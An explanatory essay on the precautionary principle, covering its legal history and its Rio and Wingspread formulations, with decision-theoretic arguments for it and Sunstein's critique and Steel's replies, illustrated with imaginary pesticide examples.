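# The Precautionary Principle and Its Critics: Pesticides, Genetically Modified Food and Mobile-Phone Radiation

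## What the precautionary principle says and how regulators judge safety

The precautionary principle is a family of principles in environmental and health policy which hold that a serious but uncertain threat can justify protective measures before the harm is proved. It is part of European Union treaties and many international environmental agreements, and governments have appealed to it over acid rain, the ozone layer and hormone-treated beef. Its defenders point to cases such as asbestos. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators disregarded the link between asbestos and lung disease because it was unproven, and the proof often came too late to prevent severe damage. Critics answer that every action, including a ban, might cause unforeseen harm, so a rule against possible harms forbids either everything or nothing. Both sides have argued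 at length over pesticides, genetically modified crops and mobile-phone radiation.

### From German clean-air law to the EU treaties

The term "precautionary principle" translates the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, from *Vorsorge*, meaning foresight or care taken in advance. Aronson, in *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle*, traces the idea to German clean-air legislation of the 1960s and 1970s. The West German government made it a guiding principle of environmental policy in a 1976 report and again in guidelines of 1986. *Precautionary principle*, a guide by Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, contrasts it with the earlier principle of danger prevention, which requires authorities to act once damage is foreseeable with reasonable probability. The precautionary principle lets them act sooner, on plausible or serious indications of a risk, and whoever causes the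 concern may then have to refute those indications.

In the 1980s West Germany used the principle to justify strict policies on acid rain and North Sea pollution. The political scientists Jordan and O'Riordan, in *The precautionary principle*, report that one German commentator at the time found at least eleven meanings for it. They add that Germany pressed the rest of Europe to adopt similar standards partly so that its own industries would not bear costs their competitors avoided. In 1987 ministers from North Sea countries adopted the idea in a declaration, which accepted that controls on the most dangerous substances might be necessary "even before a causal link has been established by absolutely clear scientific evidence".

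The principle gained its present standing in the early 1990s. Governments adopted a general version of it at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, and the Maastricht Treaty, in force from 1993, wrote it into European law. It now appears in Article 191 of the consolidated treaty text (European Union, 2012), which bases environmental policy on the principle without defining it and requires the Union to take account of scientific data and of the costs and benefits of acting or not acting. The courts have since applied the principle beyond environmental policy. In 1998 the European Court of Justice, ruling on the ban on British beef exports during the BSE ("mad cow") crisis, held that EU institutions may protect human health without waiting until the danger is fully apparent. *The 'Antechamber' of Emergencies* (Ferri, 2025) describes precaution as a general principle of EU law with some structural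 aspects still unclear.

### The Rio and Wingspread wordings

People who argue about the principle usually have one of two texts in mind. The first is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). In *The Taming of the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Applegate (2002) considers it the most authoritative formulation because so many states accept it. The second is the statement from a January 1998 meeting of 32 activists, scholars, scientists and treaty negotiators at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting, published the statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998).

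| Clause | Rio, 1992 | Wingspread, 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | States, "according to their capabilities" | Corporations, governments, communities, scientists and other individuals |
| Which harm counts | Threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment | "threats of harm to human health or the environment", with no minimum size |
| State of knowledge | "lack of full scientific certainty" | Some causal links "not fully established scientifically" |
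| What follows | Uncertainty is no reason for postponing measures | "precautionary measures should be taken" |
| Cost | Measures must be "cost-effective" | No cost test, but a duty to examine all alternatives, including no action |
| Burden of proof | No provision | On "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public" |

The Rio wording is a weak version of the principle because it only bars governments from using scientific uncertainty as a reason not to act. A government could still decline to restrict a pesticide because the restriction would cost too much. In *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, the philosophers Turner and Hartzell (2004) argue that even someone who takes no precautions at all conforms to the Rio text, as long as they never give uncertainty as the reason. Wingspread is the usual example of a strong version, which requires measures until the proponent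 has shown that the activity is safe. Turner and Hartzell note that its main sentence does not specify who should take the measures or pay for them, and that only the following sentence shifts the burden of proof.

Official statements of the precautionary principle range from weak to strong. In 1990 the British government promised precautionary action where "the balance of likely costs and benefits justifies it". The same year, the North Sea ministers promised to act against the possible effects of substances that are toxic, persist in the environment and build up in living things, "even where there is no scientific evidence" that the emissions cause the damage. Jordan and O'Riordan treat the British statement as weak and the ministers' as strong.

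### Harm condition, knowledge condition, remedy

The philosopher Neil Manson, whose analysis Turner and Hartzell take up, found that all such wordings share the same structure. They contain a harm condition, which sets how bad the possible harm must be, and a knowledge condition, which sets how much evidence there must be that the activity would cause it. When a case meets both conditions, the principle prescribes a remedy, anything from a ban to a research programme.

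Each part of the rule can be set separately, and a small change to one can reverse the verdict on the same evidence. Suppose one sound experiment on an imaginary weedkiller has found tumours in rats at high doses, studies of farmers are inconclusive, and there is no sign of damage to wildlife. A rule that bans any product when there is experimental evidence that it causes serious illness would ban this weedkiller. If only the knowledge condition were raised, to require consistent evidence from human beings, the weedkiller would stay on sale. It would also stay on sale under the original knowledge condition if the harm condition were narrowed to irreversible damage to ecosystems. With the original two conditions but a milder remedy, such as a limit on residues in food, farmers could keep spraying under tighter rules.

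Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* gives two very different versions of the principle. One bans any activity that might lead to irreversible harm. The other applies only when there is some scientific evidence of irreversible harm, and it requires a substitute only where one is feasible. Among philosophers who defend the principle, Stephen Gardiner limits it to possible catastrophes whose probabilities are unknown, while Steel wants the remedy to pass the same test as the activity it restricts.

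In practice, the knowledge condition causes most of the difficulty. The European Parliament's briefing *The precautionary principle* finds that definitions differ mainly in the degree of scientific uncertainty at which authorities may act. If the threshold is very low, practically everything counts as a threat, but if it is very high, as Turner and Hartzell observe, the principle no longer applies to the uncertain cases it was written for. The remedy is also vague, because a "precautionary measure" may mean abstaining from the activity, making the harm less likely, reducing its extent, or arranging in advance to repair it. Applegate finds no absolute demand for a ban in any of the official texts, although critics often read the principle that way.

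### The European Commission's guidelines

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is the most detailed official attempt to specify what the principle leaves open. It followed a trade dispute in which the United States called European restrictions on hormone-treated beef and genetically modified food a barrier to free trade. The Commission, the EU's executive, set two preconditions for applying the principle. Someone must have identified a potentially dangerous effect, and a scientific evaluation, as complete as possible, must have failed to determine the risk with sufficient certainty. A minority scientific opinion may count if the minority is credible and reputable.

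Whether to act at that point is, for the Commission, an "eminently political" decision, and doing nothing can be a legitimate answer. If the authorities do act, their measures should meet six requirements:

- be proportional to the chosen level of protection;
- not discriminate between comparable situations;
- be consistent with similar measures already in place;
- rest on an examination of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting;
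- remain open to review as new data arrive;
- be capable of assigning responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

Proportionality rules out aiming for zero risk but allows a total ban where no lesser measure would be enough. The cost-benefit examination covers more than money, and health takes precedence over economic considerations. Jordan and O'Riordan report that some environmental groups felt bargaining inside the Commission had gradually weakened the principle. The guidelines do not bind the courts or the member states.

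### Kinds of not knowing, and kinds of mistake

"Scientific uncertainty" covers several conditions that decision theorists distinguish, using standard terms set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In a decision under risk, one knows the possible outcomes and can assign each a probability, as an insurer can with house fires. Under uncertainty, one knows the possible outcomes but has no reliable probabilities for them. A new pesticide might harm bees, for example, but nobody can yet estimate how likely that is. Under ignorance, some of the outcomes are themselves unknown. When manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930, nobody considered that they might damage the ozone layer, and chemists didn't propose the mechanism until 1974.

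A regulator who has to decide before the evidence is complete may treat a dangerous product as safe (a missed harm, or false negative) or restrict a safe one as dangerous (a false alarm, or false positive). Better evidence reduces both errors, but with a given body of evidence, guarding against one raises the chance of the other. For example, a regulator who demands strong proof of danger will restrict few harmless products but let more harmful ones through.

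The burden of proof determines who must produce the evidence and what happens while it is missing. European law puts the burden on the manufacturer for medicines, pesticides and food additives, which stay off the market until the company has supplied the studies. The European Commission counts this approval system as one way of applying the precautionary principle. For products that need no prior approval, users, consumer groups or public authorities may have to demonstrate the danger. The Commission would let regulators shift that burden to the producer case by case but, unlike the Wingspread statement, refused to make the shift a general rule.

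### How a regulator sets a safe dose

Most decisions about chemicals don't involve this argument, because toxicologists have a routine for assessing risk. They identify what harm a substance can do, work out how the harm depends on the dose, estimate how much people take in, and combine the results to estimate the risk.

The second of these steps usually relies on animals. Suppose groups of rats receive 0, 10, 50 or 250 milligrams of a weedkiller per kilogram of body weight every day, and only the rats on 250 develop liver damage. The highest dose without a harmful effect is then 50 mg/kg. The regulator divides this by a safety factor, commonly 100. A factor of ten allows for the chance that humans are more sensitive than rats, and another ten for the differences between one human and the next. The quotient is the acceptable daily intake, the amount a person could consume every day for a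 lifetime without appreciable risk:

50 mg/kg ÷ 100 = 0.5 mg/kg a day

0.5 mg/kg × 60 kg = 30 mg a day for a 60 kg adult

For a child of 15 kg the same calculation gives 7.5 mg. If the data are poor, the regulator can use a larger factor.

The method has known weaknesses. Experimenters find only the effects they look for, and they can miss rare ones when they test small groups of animals. If a dose causes a disease in one rat out of every hundred, and the disease never occurs otherwise, a group of 50 rats has a 0.99^50, or about 60 percent, chance of showing no cases. The division also depends on some dose being harmless. That assumption may fail for substances known to damage DNA or cause cancer, and the European Commission lists refusing to set an acceptable daily intake for them among the usual safeguards.

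The Commission distinguishes this built-in caution from the precautionary principle. Scientists apply safety factors as part of their assessment, which requires data. Officials apply the principle when they must make a decision and there is too little data for the usual assessment, for instance when scientists suspect a causal link that nobody has demonstrated.

### Hazard, risk and the IARC groups

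A hazard is a capacity to cause harm at some dose. Risk, as regulators use the word, is the chance of harm at the doses people actually receive. The imaginary weedkiller is a hazard to the liver, since it injured rats at 250 mg/kg. A 60 kg adult who takes in 0.3 mg a day with food receives 0.005 mg/kg, which is one percent of the acceptable intake and one fifty-thousandth of the dose that injured the rats, so the risk is probably very small. A law that bans substances for their hazards and a law based on exposure can therefore lead to opposite decisions from the same experiment.

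The World Health Organization's cancer agency, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), classifies cancer hazards by the strength of the evidence, not the size of the risk. Group 1 means carcinogenic to humans, 2A probably carcinogenic, 2B possibly carcinogenic, and 3 not classifiable. Agents in Group 2A typically have limited evidence from humans and sufficient evidence from animals; for 2B, one of the two can be enough. Group 3 usually means that the evidence is inadequate, not that the agent is safe. Tobacco smoking and processed meat are both in Group 1. Heavy smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by about twenty, whereas eating 50 grams of processed meat a day raises the risk of bowel cancer by about 18 percent.

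### Reading studies of human beings

Comparisons of this kind use relative risk, which is how often a disease occurs in exposed people divided by how often it occurs in unexposed people. A value of 1 means no difference. If 30 of 10,000 farmers who use the weedkiller develop a certain lymphoma over twenty years, compared with 20 of 10,000 who do not use it, the relative risk is 30/20, or 1.5. In absolute terms, that is one extra case per thousand farmers over twenty years.

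Chance alone might produce such a gap, so researchers add a confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data. Here the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.85 to 2.6. Because it includes 1, many summaries would report "no significant association", yet the data are just as compatible with a more than doubled risk. On this evidence, a regulator could miss a harm by declaring the product safe or raise a false alarm by banning it. With ten times as many farmers and the same proportions, the interval would shrink to between 1.25 and 1.8, and chance would be a poor explanation.

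Studying more people does not correct errors built into a study's design. The farmers form a cohort, meaning that researchers record exposure first and then wait to see who falls ill. For a rare disease, that takes many people and many years. A case-control study starts with patients, finds comparable healthy people, and asks both groups about their past. This is much quicker and cheaper, but it depends on memory. Suppose 50 of 200 brain tumour patients and 50 of 200 healthy people really used a certain product. The patients have been searching for a cause, and 60 of them report using it. Ten of the healthy users have forgotten, so only 40 report it. This distortion, called recall bias, makes the odds of use look about 1.7 times as high among the patients, although the true ratio is 1.

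Latency, the delay between exposure and disease, can cause the opposite error by making a harmful product look safe. Mesothelioma, the cancer most closely tied to asbestos, typically appears several decades after exposure. If a product introduced in 2015 caused tumours after twenty-five years, a flawless study in 2026 would find a relative risk of 1, meaning no increase in risk. The European Commission says authorities often have to invoke the precautionary principle for effects that surface ten or twenty years after exposure, because their causes are hardest to prove and the risk can be reduced only during the exposure.

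## The case for acting before proof

Defenders of the precautionary principle point out that a regulator's two possible mistakes rarely do equal harm. A needless restriction on a weedkiller may cost growers some money for a few years, while a missed carcinogen may kill people. When the harms are that unequal, they argue, it makes sense to accept many false alarms to avoid one missed harm, and so to act on evidence that would not yet convince a scientist.

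### How probable must the harm be?

Suppose a precaution costs C and would entirely prevent a harm that has probability p and would cause a loss L. Acting costs C for certain, and not acting costs p × L on average. Acting is therefore cheaper on average whenever

p × L > C, or p > C/L

Weather forecasters call this the cost-loss model, which *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) credits to Murphy (1977) among others. Suppose keeping a weedkiller away from wells costs 10 million euros, and cleaning up contaminated groundwater would cost 200 million. Acting is then worthwhile if the probability of contamination exceeds 10/200, or 5 percent. If the probability is 8 percent, a regulator who faces a hundred such decisions and always acts will spend 1,000 million euros. One who never acts can expect eight contaminations, costing 1,600 million. Always acting therefore saves an expected 600 million,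 even though the precaution proves unnecessary in about ninety-two cases.

Few precautions prevent all of the damage. *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) also gives a threshold for this case, which amounts to C divided by the part of the loss that the precaution averts. If the precaution would save only 100 million of the 200 million, the threshold rises to 10 percent.

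Waiting for scientific proof sets a much higher threshold. Acting only once a harm is 95 percent probable is right only if the precaution costs 95 percent as much as the harm. In the groundwater case, a regulator who followed that rule would do nothing at a probability of 90 percent, and so accept an expected loss of 180 million to save 10 million.

The conventional statistical test, which people often describe as 95 percent confidence, measures how rarely chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed, not the probability of harm. By this test, the imaginary study of farmers in the previous section, with 30 lymphomas among users of a weedkiller and 20 among non-users, found "no significant association". Suppose a regulator had thought beforehand that there was a 10 percent chance that the weedkiller raises the risk by half, and a 90 percent chance that it does nothing.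 The farmers' results are about 2.7 times as likely if the weedkiller raises the risk by half as if it does nothing, so they raise the probability of harm from 10 to about 23 percent.

In *Policy Implications of Statistical Estimates*, Suzuki (2020) objects that significance tests treat uncertainty as a yes-or-no matter and ignore what a policy costs. Suzuki instead compares the expected loss with and without the policy for every possible ratio of its cost to the cost of the damage. This comparison might show, for example, that the policy is worth having as long as it costs no more than 43 percent of what the damage would.

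Anyone who weighs expected losses would accept this reasoning without a special principle, but it requires a trustworthy probability. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) states the rule only for a perfectly calibrated forecast, meaning that ice forms on 10 percent of the nights for which the forecast gives a 10 percent chance. Nobody has a record like that for a new pesticide. If experts can say only that the probability of harm lies between 1 and 20 percent, the case for acting is clear when the threshold for action is half a percent, but not when it is 5 percent. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson uses the term "tuxedo fallacy" for treating such decisions as if the odds were as well known as in a casino.

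### Choosing by the worst outcome

Some defenders therefore turn to a rule that needs no probabilities. Maximin tells one to compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a table in which higher numbers are better:

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 7 | 6 | 6 |
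| Option B | 15 | 5 | 5 |

Maximin selects A because A's worst outcome is 6 and B's is 5. Yet B is only slightly worse in Scenario 2 and more than twice as good in Scenario 1. If Scenario 1 had a probability of 99 percent, B would yield 14.9 on average and A only 6.99. Choosing A would then be absurd unless the drop from 6 to 5 were terrible.

The economists Chisholm and Clarke also defend precaution, but instead of maximin they prefer to minimise regret, the gap between what one gets and the best one could have got in the same circumstances. They like this rule because it gives some weight to benefits forgone. The two rules lead to different choices in an example of Hansson's. A lake seems to be dying, and adding iron acetate may save it, may be unnecessary, or may fail. The chemical will certainly do some harm to animals that drink the water. Hansson scores the death of the lake at −12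 and the harm to the animals at −5. The worst outcome is −17 if the chemical is added and −12 if it is not, so maximin requires leaving the lake alone. Adding the chemical can cause a regret of at most 5, while doing nothing can cause a regret of 7, so minimising regret requires adding it. Hansson replies that precaution means avoiding the worst possible outcome.

In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), Gardiner tried to rescue maximin by restricting it to cases that meet four conditions. The conditions come from John Rawls's theory of justice, and the rule is reasonable only when all of them hold. The table applies them to an imaginary insecticide, a seed coating that may make wild bees infertile.

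| Gardiner's condition | The seed coating | When the condition would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can give reliable probabilities | Laboratory bees became infertile, but there are no field data | Field trials produce a usable estimate |
| The decision-makers care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees | Farmers who rotate their crops harvest almost as much without the coating | No substitute works, and farmers lose a third of the crop |
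| The rejected option has an unacceptable possible outcome | Wild pollinators could disappear from a whole region | Bee numbers would dip locally and recover |
| The outcomes are realistic | The laboratory doses match those in pollen | The only argument is that any new chemical might harm bees |

Given the facts in the middle column, a ban is reasonable even though nobody knows how likely the disaster is. The worst result of banning the coating is a slightly smaller harvest. The argument depends on that result being acceptable, so it would also fail if farmers replaced the coating with a spray that was just as dangerous to bees. In disputes over real pesticides, growers will usually contest the condition about small gains.

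Steel thinks this success comes too easily. When all four conditions hold, many other decision rules give the same advice, so the case offers little guidance for situations where one condition fails or for the hard trade-offs common in environmental policy. Greg Bognar likewise argues that one could reach the same verdicts without any precautionary principle, by treating all outcomes as equally probable and maximising expected benefit. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes even the claim that Gardiner's rule matches our intuitions, and argues that the varied precautions navigators take match them better.

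A less drastic fix is to give bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring the rest. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends this by arguing that people may reasonably care more about worse scenarios even when they know the probabilities. This would avoid the absurd choice of A in the first table, since a 99 percent chance of 15 would still weigh heavily. The regulator would then have to decide how much extra weight to give bad outcomes, which the four conditions do not specify.

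### Steel's meta principle

Under Steel's own proposal, the "meta-precautionary principle", uncertainty is no reason for inaction in the face of a serious threat, as in the Rio wording. The principle is "meta" because it restricts the rules officials may use to choose a policy, such as a limit of 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion for arsenic in drinking water, but does not choose the policy itself.

Suppose a water agency may tighten its arsenic limit from 50 to 10 micrograms per litre only if a calculation shows that the expected benefits exceed the costs. If nobody can estimate how many illnesses the tighter limit would prevent, the agency cannot finish the calculation, and the limit stays at 50 for lack of data. Under the meta principle, the agency would need another rule, perhaps to adopt the strictest limit that waterworks can afford and revise it as data arrive. Steel rejects exclusive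 reliance on cost-benefit analysis because missing data can keep an agency from acting.

Steel gives the same answer to the charge that weak versions of the precautionary principle are empty. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the principle's best-known critic, considers them trivial because no sensible person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. *Five charges against the precautionary principle* (Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, 2002) defends the principle but partly agrees, finding that the Rio wording's ban on arguing from ignorance demands little. Steel replies that a principle is not trivial if it rules out a common way of making decisions, and that officials have often broken this one, as they did with asbestos.

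The reply works, but it establishes only a modest principle. The meta principle does not determine whether the water agency should choose 10 or 5. It also allows some kinds of cost-benefit analysis, because an economist who fills the gaps with rough probabilities is no longer letting uncertainty block the decision. Steel gets from the meta principle to a specific measure by adjusting the harm condition, the knowledge condition and the remedy to each case, subject to a test of proportionality.

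### Risks imposed on other people

Expected costs and worst cases don't show who bears the risk. Suppose that spraying earns a group of growers 20 million euros and causes expected health damage of 5 million in a nearby village. Spraying has an expected net benefit of 15 million, but the villagers bear all of the risk, receive none of the money and never agreed to it. Hansson objects to cost-benefit analysis because it adds up gains and losses regardless of who has them or whether people accepted the risk willingly.

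Munthe, in the encyclopedia entry *Precautionary Principle* (2020), points out that law and common morality already treat imposing a risk as something that can be wrong in itself. Someone who drives through a village at twice the speed limit has done wrong even if nobody gets hurt. Munthe argues that if harm to others can justify limits on liberty, so can an unjustified risk to others. But precautions also have morally significant drawbacks, including new risks, and the task is to decide which drawbacks are worth accepting. Munthe also finds that rights-based theories tend to assume, rather than show, that exposure to a risk is equivalent to harm.

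Another moral argument is that a government's duty not to harm people outweighs its duty to do them good. On this view, approving a pesticide that poisons people is worse than forgoing one that would have helped them. Steel objects that a ban is also a government action. If it ruins farmers or raises food prices, the government has caused that harm, while protecting people from the pesticide falls under the duty to do good. The philosopher Stephen John, who had proposed the argument, later wrote in *In Defence of Bad Science and Irrational Policies* (2010) that no simple distinction can be maintained between doing environmental harm and allowing it. He instead based precaution on fairness between those who impose risks and those who bear them.

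The risk of irreversible damage is a further reason for caution. Suppose a new product would bring benefits of 30 million euros over its lifetime, 5 million of them in the first year, but has a 20 percent chance of permanently ruining an aquifer, a loss of 100 million euros. Researchers could find out in a year whether it would.

- If the regulator approves the product now and withdraws it after a year should it prove harmful, the expected result is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × (5 − 100), or 5 million.
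- If the regulator waits a year and approves it only if it proves safe, the expected result is 0.8 × 25, or 20 million.

Approving the product now looks worthwhile on its own, but waiting is better. If the damage could be reversed for 10 million, approving now would yield 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × (5 − 10), or 23 million, and would be better than waiting. The economists Arrow and Fisher showed in 1974 that options that can be undone deserve extra value when better information may arrive. The argument does not always favour a ban. Chisholm and Clarke note that inaction can be the irreversible choice, as with greenhouse gases that stay in the atmosphere for a century or more. Few harms are strictly permanent, and in a review of Steel's book, Neil Manson complains that Steel in practice counts damage as irreversible when recovery takes a long time, without saying how long.

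### Who should have to produce the evidence

In the aquifer example, the legal scholar Noah Sachs would have the company pay for the year of research. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends the strong version of the principle as a presumption in favour of regulating serious threats, and the seller has to overcome that presumption.

Part of the argument is that making sales depend on evidence of safety gives a manufacturer a reason to collect that evidence. The manufacturer also knows the product best, can build the cost of testing into its price, and profits from the sales. If a product instead counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, the manufacturer has a reason to avoid testing it, because any study might supply the evidence for a ban. Sachs's main example of such a rule is the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which, as it stood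 in 2011, required the Environmental Protection Agency to prove an "unreasonable risk" before restricting a chemical. The act did not require routine risk assessment, and basic toxicity data were missing for most chemicals in cookware, toys and food packaging. Sachs also makes a moral argument that people who want to expose others to a possible hazard owe them an investigation first.

Drug licensing shows how the strong version can work, because it already puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. In the United States, a company must test a new medicine, usually in animals and then in patients, and satisfy the Food and Drug Administration before selling it. The company does not have to prove that the medicine is harmless, and the agency approves many cancer drugs with severe side effects because their benefits are greater. Sachs thinks the strong version is compatible with weighing costs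 and benefits, provided that the company bears the burden of proof, but does not want to apply this arrangement to every risk.

Requiring a company to prove that its product carries no risk amounts to a ban, because no company can meet that demand. Ahteensuu (2007), in *Defending the Precautionary Principle Against Three Criticisms*, explains that nobody can show that an activity has no harmful effects, because nobody can test for effects that no one has thought of. A company can show at most that its product lacks the harms that the assessors identified. Ahteensuu cites an Austrian minister who nevertheless demanded on television that applicants seeking approval for genetically modified products exclude any risk.

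Putting the burden on companies also gives them control over much of the evidence. David Gee writes in the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* (2013) that the leaded petrol industry did almost all the research on its own product from 1925 until the 1970s, which left the authorities dependent on what it chose to publish. The incentive to produce data is therefore a good argument for Sachs's rule only if someone else can check the data. A licensing agency can help by prescribing the tests in advance and demanding all the results.

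### What scientists should believe and what regulators should do

Many scientists worry instead that a principle permitting action on weak evidence will corrupt science. Around 2000, Gail Charnley, a former president of the Society for Risk Analysis, compared the dispute between risk analysis and the precautionary principle to the one between evolution and creationism.

Sandin and colleagues reply that "unscientific" can mean either contradicting scientific findings, as creationism does, or containing something that science alone cannot supply. A decision rule is unscientific only in the second sense, because it includes a judgement about how much evidence is enough for action. The rule "act only on full proof" includes such a judgement too. A cautious regulator and a demanding one can read the same studies, give each the same weight and agree that a harm is 23 percent probable, but still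 disagree about whether that is enough to justify action.

Scientists have good reason to demand strong evidence before accepting a result. Other researchers build on accepted results, so a false one can mislead them for years, whereas a true effect not yet accepted remains open to further study. This reasoning does not take into account the damage that a pesticide might do in the meantime. Sandin and colleagues remark that it would be a strange coincidence if the level of evidence that suits research always suited practical decisions too. John similarly distinguishes ordinary science, which aims at truth, from regulatory science, which aims mainly at reducing harm.

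A regulator can be right to restrict a weedkiller even when a toxicologist is right that nobody has established a link between it and lymphoma. Regulators already work this way when they apply a safety factor of 100, which they can do without believing that people are a hundred times as sensitive as rats.

Some defenders want caution to shape beliefs as well as actions. Martin Peterson has argued that decision-makers should seek beliefs that are likely to protect health, even if those beliefs are less likely to be true. This version is open to the objection, made by critics John Harris and Søren Holm, that someone who systematically discounts reassuring evidence will end up with a distorted picture of the world, and may then take precautions against the wrong things.

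In practice, it is hard to separate deciding what to believe from deciding what to do. Before a regulator sees any result, toxicologists have decided how many animals to test, how to classify a doubtful tumour and when to call a finding positive, and each choice affects whether a false alarm or a missed harm is more likely. Steel concludes that concern for health may legitimately influence such choices, as long as it never overrides the pursuit of truth. Manson's review raises the problem that the same concern may then be counted two or three times: when scientists choose cautious methods, when a government chooses a precautionary approach, and when officials apply a precautionary rule to the results. Scientists could reduce this danger by reporting how probable they think the harm is and which cautious assumptions went into the estimate, so that regulators do not add a safety margin that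 the estimate already includes.

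## The case against: paralysis, incoherence and the costs of caution

Cass Sunstein argues that caution can do harm, because a ban or a delay can also lead to deaths. If he is right, adding one safety margin to another can add to that harm.

### Risks on every side

Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), takes a very demanding strong version and applies it to regulation itself:

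1. Regulators must act against any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and acting is expensive.
2. Regulation also creates possible risks to health, safety or the environment.
3. Regulators must therefore act against the risks of leaving a product alone and against the risks of restricting it, so every option is forbidden, including half measures.

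The second step needs the most support, and Sunstein gives three reasons for it. One is that restrictions take away benefits. The long testing that keeps dangerous medicines off the market also keeps good ones from patients who need them. Limits on genetically modified food might deprive poor countries of cheaper and more nourishing crops.

Restrictions can also push people towards something just as bad. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal, and some substitutes for asbestos are themselves carcinogenic. If a strict arsenic limit makes a small waterworks too expensive to run, its customers may dig private wells that contain more arsenic.

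The third reason is that regulation costs money, and poorer people die younger. Sunstein cites estimates of one extra death for every $7.25 million or every $15 million of regulatory spending. In 2001 the US government considered cutting the arsenic limit for drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion, at a cost of over $200 million a year. Estimates of the lives saved ran from 5 to 112 a year. At the rates Sunstein cites, the spending would cause between 13 and 28 deaths a year, so the net effect could range from 99 lives saved a year to 23 lost. Economists dispute whether such deaths occur at all, and Sunstein does not endorse either rate. But a reasonable suspicion of such deaths is enough for the objection to hold, because if the precautionary principle accepts speculative evidence that arsenic is harmful, it must also accept speculative evidence that the limit is.

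### Why people overlook the risks of caution

Many people nevertheless believe that the strong version provides clear guidance. Sunstein argues that they believe this because they notice only some of the risks, for reasons psychologists have studied.

Loss aversion is the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. In experiments, people given a coffee mug valued it far more highly than people who weren't given one. People see a new pesticide's possible harms as losses, but the harvest forgone under a ban as only a missed gain. A belief that nature is benign has a similar effect. Most of the public thinks natural chemicals are safer than man-made ones, but in one survey 85 percent of toxicologists rejected the statement that natural chemicals are generally less harmful. People also judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability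 heuristic. People on flood plains are much less likely to buy flood insurance when there has been no recent flood.

The flood example shows that the same psychology can produce too little caution. Sunstein concedes that people are often unrealistically optimistic and that officials may neglect harms that appear only years later. A defender could therefore present the precautionary principle as a counterweight. Sunstein replies that the people who would benefit from a restricted product may be neglected too. European limits on aflatoxin, a carcinogen found in some imported foods, were expected to prevent about one death a year in the EU. World Bank economists estimated that the limits would cut African exports of cereals, dried fruits and nuts to the EU by 64 percent.

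Sunstein accepts some precautions. In the 2003 article, he accepted cheap measures against uncertain risks and said regulators should pay careful attention to unlikely catastrophes. But he warned that planning for the worst case can divert money to the hazards scientists understand least, when gathering more information might be wiser. In the 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, he accepted a narrower "anti-catastrophe principle" for catastrophic harms whose probability nobody can estimate.

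### Serious threats and unequal risks

The economist Alan Randall replies that Sunstein attacks a principle hardly anyone holds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Randall argues that Sunstein assumes any risk triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are usually about equal. Most real versions require a serious and credible threat. Randall's supporters also point to the European Environment Agency's histories of asbestos and other hazards, in which much more harm came from not regulating than from regulating.

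The first half of the reply is only partly fair, since Sunstein already sets aside threats with no scientific plausibility. Requiring a serious harm removes many conflicts, because a small rise in food prices would no longer count against a ban. But Steel points out that conflicts remain when the side effects of a precaution also reach the threshold, because the principle then recommends both for and against it. For example, giving up nuclear power to prevent accidents could worsen global warming, and both are serious and credible threats.

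The histories are also weak evidence of what is typical, because they were largely chosen as cases in which governments had acted too late. Still, Randall needs to show only that the two sides are often unequal and that a regulator can take this into account. Randall agrees that a precaution should not raise the overall level of threat. Sunstein replies that a principle amended in this way is "much less distinctive" and comes close to weighing benefits against costs.

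Per Sandin suggested instead judging a precaution only against the danger it is meant to prevent. Giving antibiotics before surgery would then be precautionary with respect to infection, even if it encourages resistant bacteria. Steel rejects this because nobody has a good reason to ignore resistance when deciding how doctors should prescribe antibiotics.

### Steel's proportionality test

Steel's own solution is a two-part test. *Consistency* requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* requires officials to choose the least costly measure that meets the first requirement.

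The imaginary seed coating may make wild bees infertile, and in this example they encounter it only in pollen. One version of the principle that Steel favours calls for phasing out or severely restricting any activity that could cause a catastrophe by a scientifically plausible mechanism. If losing a region's wild pollinators counts as a catastrophe, this version requires action against the coating. The table compares three possible measures.

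| Measure | Cost per year | Could the measure cause a catastrophe? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the coating and let farmers return to an older spray | €10 million | Yes, the spray could plausibly wipe out the fish in a river basin | Fails consistency |
| Ban both, so that farmers must rotate their crops | €40 million | No, harvests would be slightly smaller | Passes, but costs more |
| Ban the spray, and allow the coating only on crops harvested before they flower | €25 million | No, the bees would not meet the coating | Passes and is cheapest |

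Officials should choose the third measure. A warning label would cost even less, but this version requires a severe restriction on the coating, and a label would not impose one.

Suppose that any conceivable mechanism were enough. Someone could imagine that crop rotation would spread a fungus and cause a famine, so the second and third measures would fail as well. Steel would conclude that officials should not use such a low knowledge condition here. The test thus uses Sunstein's argument to reject unusable versions of the principle. The test may also leave officials with nothing to recommend. If scientists had good evidence that every restriction on the coating could cause a famine, this version could not justify any of them.

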